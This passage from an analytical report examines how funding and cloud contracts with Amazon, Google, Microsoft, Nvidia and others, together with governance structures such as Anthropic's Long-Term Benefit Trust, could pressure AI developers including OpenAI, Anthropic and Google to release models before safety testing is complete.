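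Amazon attached the contract to the filing with many passages blacked out. Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI had two business days to tell Amazon it had met the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. OpenAI could therefore have received the $35 billion within about a week and a half of meeting the milestone.

If a listing triggered the payment, the money would have come more slowly, though normally still before the listing itself. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after filing confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at least six weeks before it expected its shares to start trading. Amazon then had to pay on the later of two dates: four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI made its prospectus public. If OpenAI had given notice on 1 March for a listing on 12 April, and published its prospectus on 15 March, Amazon would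 have had to pay on 29 March.

The two companies fixed the share price at about $688 in February. If neither event had happened by 31 December 2028, and Amazon had not chosen to buy, the commitment would have lapsed. The companies could also change or waive any term by written agreement. This makes every deadline less strict, because a developer that narrowly misses a target can ask its investor for more time.

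### The cloud contract behind the investment

OpenAI also agreed to expand its $38 billion computing contract with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by $100 billion over eight years. That averages $12.5 billion a year, so in four years OpenAI would pay Amazon the equivalent of its whole $50 billion investment. Amazon announced that, as part of the deal, OpenAI would use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Relying on Amazon's chips would make it harder for OpenAI to move that work elsewhere.

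A third contract, the Joint Collaboration Agreement, covers products. AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents. GeekWire reported that the two companies also planned a service in which agents could remember earlier work, and that OpenAI expected to launch it within a few months.

Amazon's $35 billion commitment would have ended if either company had validly ended the collaboration agreement. This is the most direct way a late product could have cost OpenAI the money. If the agreement had required a working service by September, for example, and OpenAI's safety team had wanted to wait until December, waiting would have risked the investment as well as three months' sales. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether it sets delivery dates or makes allowance for safety problems.

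Amazon also blacked out two conditions about commercial agreements, the definition of a material breach and the definition of a "Specified Event". OpenAI had to report a Specified Event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it, and again when it ended. If one began before a listing and was still under way a year afterwards, the commitment would lapse. A lawsuit or a regulator's order would fit that description, and a long suspension of an important service might too, but the published text gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

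### Did the milestone concern AGI?

Two days before the companies signed, while the terms were still under negotiation, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people who had been in touch with OpenAI's executives. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed that report, so it is not separate confirmation. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), an analysis of Amazon's accounts, attributed the AGI condition to the Financial Times as well.

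The press reports were right about the amounts and the listing, which makes the rest of their account more believable. But Amazon has not published a definition of the milestone, and its public description of the deal does not mention AGI. Amazon also said the money would follow "in the coming months". That timing would be strange if the companies were waiting for AGI, but less so if they both expected a listing first.

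Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon contract had no AGI clause. But his remark fits press reports of such a clause just as well, because the reported condition would have made Amazon pay, whereas AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights under its old contract.

### How OpenAI came to receive the rest

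Amazon paid the $35 billion without waiting for a listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing Amazon's 31 July filing, reported that the company paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion in July. Amazon did not give a reason.

The contract rules out a stock market listing as the explanation, because a listing would have triggered payment only after OpenAI published its prospectus. By July, OpenAI had filed only confidentially.

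The milestone also probably doesn't explain the first $13.7 billion. If OpenAI had met it, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it bought only 39% of them. The contract allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented Amazon from buying everything, and a redacted phrase after the requirement to buy all the shares may contain another exception. But a voluntary purchase is a simpler explanation for the split. For the final $21.3 billion, the published terms are consistent with either a voluntary purchase or a milestone met in July.

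A secondhand account of the Financial Times' reporting supports the explanation that Amazon made both payments voluntarily. According to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial site, OpenAI had met neither condition and Amazon chose to pay early. People familiar with the deal reportedly said that Amazon agreed to this only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their cloud contract in April. This summary is weak evidence by itself, but the timing is consistent with it, since Amazon made its first additional payment in the same quarter as the renegotiation.

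If this account is right, OpenAI got the money by gaining the right to sell its products through Amazon, and didn't have to finish or release any particular model. The conditions also had little time to affect its decisions, because Amazon paid in full within five months of signing.

Amazon's reason for paying so soon is less clear. It may have paid early because OpenAI needed cash for computing, some of which it buys from Amazon. The fixed price was also attractive if OpenAI's value was rising. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, $35 billion of shares bought at the February price would be worth about $51 billion, before allowing for any new shares. But Amazon could have kept that price until the end of 2028, so the price explains the timing less well.

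### SoftBank's condition and the chip deals

SoftBank had set a different condition on an earlier investment. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but said it could cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank finished paying in December.

To meet this condition, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It could not have met the condition by releasing a model, but the condition may still have affected later releases, because the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and changed how the nonprofit controls the company. With at least $10 billion at stake, OpenAI had a strong reason to settle before the deadline. This also gave the attorneys general more bargaining power, and they used the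 negotiations to secure a safety committee that can halt a release.

Nvidia's first plan tied its investment to how much computing capacity OpenAI built. In September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems into operation. On average, Nvidia would have contributed $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so OpenAI and its other backers would have had to cover nearly three-quarters of the cost.

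Nvidia's letter of intent did not bind it to invest, and the $30 billion it committed in February 2026 was much less than the original figure. Reuters reported that Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to pay their $30 billion in three instalments. If these payments fall due on fixed dates, they give OpenAI no target to rush to meet, and OpenAI would lose less by postponing a model than it would if the instalments were tied to sales.

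In October 2025, the chip designer AMD offered its own shares to OpenAI, its customer, rather than investing in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, it could buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages, as it installed the chips and AMD's share price rose. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips, but it has to order and install the chips first.

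### Which conditions could hasten a release

These conditions reward very different things, and a quick release would help OpenAI meet only some of them.

| What the condition rewards | Example | Would an earlier release help? |
|---|---|---|
| A stock market listing | Amazon's $35bn | Indirectly, by raising sales before the listing |
| A capability | The AGI milestone reported in Amazon's deal | Only if the test depends on sales, profits or use |
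| A governance change | SoftBank's 2025 investment | No |
| Data centres built | Nvidia's 2025 plan and AMD's share offer | No, but new sales would help pay for the equipment |

A condition based on what a model can do mainly encourages faster training, because OpenAI can meet it in a laboratory without letting anyone outside use the model. It gives OpenAI a reason to finish training early and to interpret ambiguous results generously, but not to shorten safety tests before a release. A financial condition, like the profit threshold reportedly agreed with Microsoft in 2023, would require OpenAI to sell the technology. Because of Amazon's redaction, readers can't tell whether the milestone rewarded research or sales.

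If OpenAI announced too early that it had built AGI, it would also draw closer attention from regulators and its own safety committee, and might have to postpone the model's release. A company short of cash might accept those consequences in return for $35 billion, but it would have less reason to if other investors were waiting.

Conditions about construction probably have the weakest direct effect on release dates, because a developer can install every chip on schedule while keeping its newest model private. The pressure to release comes later, when the developer has to pay for the equipment and electricity. SoftBank's condition did not create such bills, though its effects on OpenAI's governance may last longer than the effects of any single payment.

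When the condition is a listing, the size of the incentive depends on how soon the contract expires. Suppose Amazon had not yet paid, and a three-month delay to an important model pushed the listing back by three months. At 5% interest, receiving $35 billion three months late would cost OpenAI about $440 million. That is less than half of the $1 billion in sales that the hypothetical developer in the first section would lose by waiting one month. But if the same delay pushed the listing from November 2028 to February 2029, OpenAI would lose its right to the entire $35 billion. It could look for other investors or ask Amazon to extend the deadline, but it would be negotiating from a weak position.

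### The listing OpenAI still plans

Amazon's payment removed that deadline, but OpenAI still wants to go public. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). New models help produce that growth. In November, Brockman also said that OpenAI expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

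OpenAI has meanwhile found it harder to raise money privately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI now hoped to raise no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had expected. A company in this position has more to gain from a successful model launch shortly before a listing.

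OpenAI also has more to lose from a bad launch. A serious failure during the share sale could force it to rewrite its prospectus, postpone the listing or accept a lower price. OpenAI therefore has good reason both to test thoroughly and to launch well before the sale, so that investors can see the results. These aims conflict if a model is late and the listing date is already fixed.

Amazon expects a customary lock-up after OpenAI's listing, a period when existing investors cannot sell, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. So it would not benefit from a launch that raised OpenAI's share price for a week and then went wrong. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose less than most of OpenAI's shareholders if a delay sent customers to Claude.

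### What happens when a developer wants to slow down

Amazon has been spending heavily while it waits for its AI investments to pay off. It expected capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for buildings and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon's measure leaves out purchases of other companies' shares, so that figure does not include the money for OpenAI. Chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that AWS sales would grow 40% in each of the next two years.

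The Bank of England warned in 2025 that increased borrowing to pay for AI could add to risks in the financial system. The share prices of companies like Amazon also depend partly on AI delivering the profits investors expect, so trouble at one company could spread to others.

Amazon and Nvidia invest in OpenAI, which spends much of its money on computing and chips. Investors value all three companies partly on the sales they expect from such spending. If OpenAI sharply cut its spending plans, its suppliers could lose future orders and some of the value of their OpenAI shares. They might then find it harder to borrow and have less money to invest in OpenAI or its competitors.

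Postponing one model by a few months would probably not trigger this, because OpenAI could use its computing for research and keep paying its suppliers. Amazon's exposure is also limited, since the $12.5 billion a year from the expanded contract is only about 7% of AWS's current annual sales. Stopping the training of larger models for a year or two would be far more serious, because OpenAI has ordered computing on the assumption that it will keep growing. It would have to pay for capacity it no longer wanted or persuade its suppliers to release it from its orders.

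OpenAI's suppliers might agree to change its orders, because their dependence on such a large customer gives it bargaining power. Amazon would rather renegotiate an order than see OpenAI fail, especially now that it has paid the full $50 billion and can no longer withhold an instalment. OpenAI would be in a much weaker position if several developers slowed down together, because its suppliers would then have many cancelled orders at once and could less easily afford to release any one customer from its contract.

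## Anthropic: investors that are also suppliers, and a trust that elects the board

Far more is public about Amazon's deal with Anthropic than about its deal with OpenAI, where Amazon blacked out the milestone that would have released most of its money. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and US law required it to describe its finances, main contracts and governance beforehand. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

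Anthropic has given its corporate partners almost no votes but has promised them hundreds of billions of dollars. Its case therefore helps show whether partner funding can push a developer to deploy faster even when the partners don't control the developer.

### What the partners have invested and what they are owed

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes Google's and Amazon's funding terms, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the sums that Microsoft and Nvidia promised in November 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum payments in the November amendment.

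| Partner | Investment | Further funding on offer | Minimum that Anthropic must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10.0bn in 2026, besides earlier sums | Up to $20bn, partly tied to revenue | $121.3bn by July 2033 |
| Amazon | About $5.0bn in 2026, besides $6.2bn in older loans | Up to $15bn, tied to computing capacity | $110.0bn by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn, promised in 2025 | – | $44.9bn by June 2033 |
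| Nvidia | Up to $10bn, promised in 2025 | – | – |

Google's further funding is the part most likely to reward an early launch. Anthropic can ask for the money until December 2030 if it meets targets for revenue over the previous 12 months and conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic blacked out the targets but said it had exceeded them in the past. Rijo's $30 billion figure for the further funding probably includes the $10 billion Google has already paid.

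A short delay in releasing a model is unlikely to make Anthropic miss a 12-month sales target. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so losing $1 billion of sales would reduce a 12-month total by no more than 3%. If it did miss, Google could defer its $20 billion payment. A three-month deferral would cost Anthropic about $250 million at 5% interest, less than a successful new model might earn in a month.

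Amazon will pay its $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Launching a model early would not help Anthropic reach those milestones, although it eventually needs sales to pay for the capacity.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth much more than Amazon has paid for it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September, including $146.2 billion of convertible notes. These notes are the older loans, which bear no interest, and they have not converted into shares because that would take Amazon above the 12% ownership limit in its agreement with Anthropic. Google's limit is 14.99%, and either company can waive its own. Amazon's holding is worth about 16% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing, so the limit restricts Amazon's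 share ownership more than its financial exposure to Anthropic's success.

The notes have continued to distort Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) put Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge.

Like Microsoft with its stake in OpenAI, Amazon has reason to worry about a reckless launch as well as a late one. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $24 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has to spend on Amazon's cloud in an average year.

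Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic the rent on its leased chips. Under a contract that Rijo found among the prospectus exhibits, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its quarterly lease fees with notes instead of cash. The notes accrue interest at 9% a year, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way at the 9% rate, it would owe about $1.19 billion after two years. The credit is expensive, but it could help Anthropic get through some months of weak sales without launching a model to raise cash.

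### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend range from about $475 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they count different things. Kahn's $475 billion covers purchases of cloud services. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, account for $389.9 billion of it. Chip leases bring Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for leases alone. This is well above the $275 billion for chips implied by Kahn's figures, perhaps because it includes other infrastructure, such as data centres.

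The highest figure, $895.4 billion, comes from the November amendment. It covers all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after the end of September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Nearly all the money is for compute and infrastructure, and Anthropic will pay it over about two decades. The total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Much of that is for capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, and the price will depend on how much capacity arrives.

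Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks signed computing contracts, classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion, are among the hardest to avoid. Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

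The SpaceXAI contracts are much less binding. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But from early 2027 either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice then, it would pay a little over $9 billion during the notice period. Anthropic would have three months to find a great deal of computing capacity elsewhere if SpaceXAI gave notice.

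### Income that customers can stop paying

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend very little by comparison. Kahn reported that about 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can stop at short notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only $10.8 billion of sales that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

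| What the total counts | Commitments | Contracted sales as a share | Commitments per $1 of contracted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2bn | 3.9% | $26 |
| Cloud services | $475bn | 2.3% | $44 |
| Cloud services and chip leases | $750bn | 1.4% | $69 |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $895.4bn | 1.2% | $83 |

These ratios exaggerate the danger because they compare many years of bills with a small part of Anthropic's future income. Usage fees don't count as contracted sales until customers use the model, even for daily users. A comparison over one year is fairer. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after September, and its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Sales at that rate would almost cover the computing bill but leave nothing for salaries and other costs.

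Anthropic therefore warns in its prospectus, a document for which it is legally liable, that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. This is the clearest statement the developers have published of how partner funding could speed up releases. A developer can attract customers by lowering prices or hiring salespeople, but a better model is probably the most effective way.

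This warning shows that Anthropic expects to need the growth. It doesn't prove that the company has ever shortened a safety test to pay a bill, and companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to the relative quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. Growth of 47% in a quarter is still fast, but if a few disappointing models can reduce growth this much, Anthropic has a strong reason to release their replacements soon.

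Anthropic's customers have mostly chosen to spend more. By the end of September, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to the retention figure that Rijo cites. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. Anthropic is also offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. If many accept, its income will become more predictable and a delay in releasing a model will matter less.

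Rapid growth also hides how rigid the costs are. Zinner noted that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of it in the first half of 2026, because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 add up to $12.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, but this is hard to reconcile with the quarterly results, since spending would have had to fall in the second quarter while revenue more than doubled. In the third quarter the share was 58%. It would have been 78% if revenue had been 25% lower and spending the same.

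### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. The donation charges involved no cash payment, and without them Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

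Anthropic told investors that short-term computing capacity currently costs significantly more than similar capacity under its long contracts. If it cost 50% more, a figure invented for illustration, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the $1.7 billion saved would have turned Anthropic's loss into a profit. A developer therefore pays heavily for the freedom to cut its computing bill at short notice. Investors who want a profit will push it towards long contracts, which are cheaper but which it must pay for even when a model is late.

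### Why Anthropic can afford to wait

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $14.8 billion of unused credit. Its initial public offering raised about $91.6 billion before expenses, and investors privately bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same time, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The cash, short-term investments and proceeds from both sales total nearly $250 billion, or about three and a half times the computing commitments due in a year.

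That account doesn't include the private buyers' names, but partners hold most of Anthropic's non-voting shares, so some of the money may have come from them. Google had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. If it used the option, the $20 billion it still offers would shrink by up to $10 billion.

If revenue stays at $68 billion a year, Anthropic pays the $69.8 billion due on its commitments, and its other costs (excluding the donation charge) stay at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, a rough calculation puts its shortfall at about $25 billion. If the customers who pay by use also cut their spending by a quarter, the shortfall would grow to about $38 billion. The reserves would cover either amount several times over. In the hypothetical example in the first section, delaying a model by a month cost at most $1 billion, so Anthropic should easily be able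 to afford a delay of several months.

The company's reserves can cover a pause, but a lasting fall in revenue would be harder to survive. After the first year, more than $800 billion of the signed commitments would remain, including payments for capacity that suppliers have yet to build. The reserves could not sustain the company if its business stopped growing.

Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver, so some of those payments will also come later than planned. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late, Sean reported. When a data centre is late, Anthropic's bill falls, but the company may have to rent short-term capacity at a higher price.

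The high price of short-term computing suggests that Anthropic's long contracts are now worth more than it pays for them, so a supplier that took back unwanted capacity could resell it without losing money. Anthropic could therefore probably renegotiate some contracts now if it needed to, but in a slump suppliers would be more likely to hold it to its minimum payments.

Anthropic can therefore easily afford a delay of a few months. The pressure comes from the growth it needs over several years, which gives the directors more freedom over any single release than the size of the commitments would suggest.

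### Who can vote

Anthropic's prospectus divides its common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly corporate partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
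| E | Employees other than founders | On certain limited matters | No |

Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and, according to the prospectus, are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so no investor can appoint a trustee.

The founders' share was new in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to protect its leaders from the pressure of outside shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote the shares held by two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke, according to Rijo.

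### Whether the partners could force a launch

If Anthropic's directors wanted to hold back a finished model for three months and every partner objected, the partners would have no votes to remove the directors. They could try to win over the public shareholders, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and normally only the trust chooses the majority of the board. A partner's shares gain votes if it sells them to an unrelated buyer, but the sale would not reduce the founders' percentage.

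The partners might not object strongly to a delay. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are entitled to their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic launches a model, so they would lose little cloud income. They would, however, miss some sales of the new model through their own platforms, and their shares might fall.

The partners would still have influence through future supply. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has ordered, and a supplier can decide which customer gets scarce chips first. But there is no public evidence that a partner has used its role as a supplier to influence a release.

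Anthropic seems to have kept its partners from controlling it. But no matter who has the votes, it would still owe about $5.8 billion a month on its computing commitments during the three-month delay. The directors, including those the trust elects, are responsible for a company that has to make those payments.

The listing adds pressure from the share price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors must be counting on years of rapid growth. If news of the delay lowered the price by 3%, shareholders would lose $45 billion on paper. Public investors couldn't vote out the founders, but many employees own shares and might be as unhappy about the loss as the public investors.

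Because the partners hold non-voting shares, Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant to reveal conflicts of interest. Companies that list in the United States have to name their main holders and report dealings with people close to them, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that these rules apply to owners of voting shares. Anthropic described many of the terms elsewhere, but investors have to piece the relationships together themselves.

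### The limits of the trust

The trust has much less direct power over a release than the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt one. The trust's share carries no general vote, so it has to work through the directors it elects. If those directors approved a dangerous launch, the trustees could replace them, but probably not before customers had the model.

The trust has a board majority only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October, the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat was empty. The trust's directors therefore had three of the six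 votes, and if the board had split along these lines over a launch, the rules at the time would have let Dario Amodei break the tie.

Under the prospectus, the trust is entitled to a majority of the board's authorised seats, including any that are empty. Leaving a seat open for a few months would be harmless at most companies, but if the seat is one the trust fills, the trust can lose its majority among serving directors. The trustees can prevent this by appointing someone promptly.

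The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz. This is probably one of the limited matters on which the employees' Class E shares can vote. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and guessed that the trust's agreement, which was then private, did.

An override makes some sense, because trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise become incompetent or eccentric, and nobody could remove them. Requiring the employees' support also stops the founders from acting alone. But an override would move the decision from people with no money at stake to people who may have most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares. Class E shares have no financial value, but employees also hold ordinary shares or options, which do.

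OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their directors' decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's staff could help to defeat the trust just by voting. Anthropic has slightly weakened the threat of leaving, since employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but losing a vote is unlikely to stop someone willing to give up a job.

Much therefore depends on what the staff want. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about the dangers of AI, and they might side with the trustees against a reckless launch. But they might also believe that Anthropic is safer than its competitors and must not fall behind them. They would then have both financial and safety reasons to favour the launch.

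These rules may be tested soon. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger additional safety requirements. If following them delayed a product, the directors would have to decide how much growth to give up, and the trustees would see how the directors they had elected weighed growth against safety.

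### Is commercial success necessary for safety?

Anthropic defends its business as part of its mission. It argues that researchers need access to the most capable models to study how they fail, and that a company without large sales could not keep training them. It also argues that a successful company can show competitors that careful development pays, and that governments are more likely to listen to it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists five goals, one of which is for safety to become a universal practice backed by law. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that Anthropic needs help from other organisations and governments to achieve some of its aims.

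The argument is reasonable, because a small laboratory that refused all partner funding would not have a model important enough for a pause to matter, and few lawmakers would ask its opinion. Dario Amodei made a more modest version of the case in the company's video for investors, where he said Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while delivering benefits and running a viable business.

But the argument includes no limit on how much revenue Anthropic needs. Almost any launch will bring in money that could pay for safety research or increase the company's influence, so the directors could use the same reasoning to approve every one. To show that commerce serves safety, Anthropic would sometimes have to give up sales. It has since postponed training its next model, which is some evidence that it will give them up.

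Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests conflict with the mission. For now, that power rests mostly with the founders, because they can block any change shareholders want and can overrule the trust with the employees' help. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders' mistakes.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus more critically. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He expects the founders to run it indefinitely and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left. In his view, the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen fit that description. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors,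 and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. None is known for work on AI safety, although Narasimhan has experience in an industry that tests products for years before selling them.

His point about the tone of the prospectus is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic wrote the prospectus to sell shares, and a company that emphasized its willingness to sacrifice profits might have had to accept a lower price. The tone shows how Anthropic wanted to appear to investors, but not what its directors would do with a dangerous model. But investors who bought shares in an apparently normal company may feel misled if it later gives up a year's growth for safety.

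The most worrying part of his account is his reading of Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Anthropic can use a model this way without releasing it. If he is right, the need for revenue could make the company rush its most dangerous internal research, even if it still tested its products carefully before release.

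## Google and xAI: fast releases without an outside corporate partner

In 2025, Google and Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, each released a leading model before publishing a report on its safety. No outside cloud company was financing either developer, so their releases can help separate the effect of partner money from that of competition.

### How Google and xAI paid for their models

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, mainly from advertising profits, so no outside investor could withhold an instalment if Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Google also trained the model on its own chips, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

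Google's other businesses may pressure DeepMind to release models quickly, much as an outside partner would. The search business needs good models to keep users from moving to ChatGPT, and the cloud business sells models to companies that could buy them from Microsoft instead. By 2026 Google seemed to be building DeepMind's models into products across the company, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026). If DeepMind dislikes the pressure, it can't take its models to another cloud. But Alphabet would bear all the damage to Google's reputation from a bad release, so it has more reason for caution than an investor that owns a quarter of a developer.

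xAI is a less tidy comparison. In December 2024 it announced a $6 billion funding round that included the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, so it had suppliers among its shareholders. Shortly before Grok 4 came out, it raised another $10 billion, half of it debt, according to the bank Morgan Stanley. It had no cloud company that both financed its training and sold its models, but it did have interest to pay.

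### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". According to TIME, Google gave the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days, saying it wanted to reach more people "asap". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that Google had already run safety tests. She said it would publish the results after the experimental stage in a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results.

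Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and detailed test results on 28 April. A longer technical report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of the company's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It did reach an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets its early-warning thresholds well below the critical levels so that, if one model stays under them, it can assume the next few models will not be dangerous either. Tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence about Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore reasonably release a model before finishing its dangerous-capability tests, but it is unclear whether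 it did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported two possible explanations for the thin first card from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and withheld the results until the full launch. Doshi's statement supports the second explanation, although she may have meant routine tests for offensive or harmful answers. Either way, Google worked quickly. The model's training data ran to January 2025, so Google finished training it, refined it and did any testing before the release in less than three months.

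Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of breaking promises made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive, they argued that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

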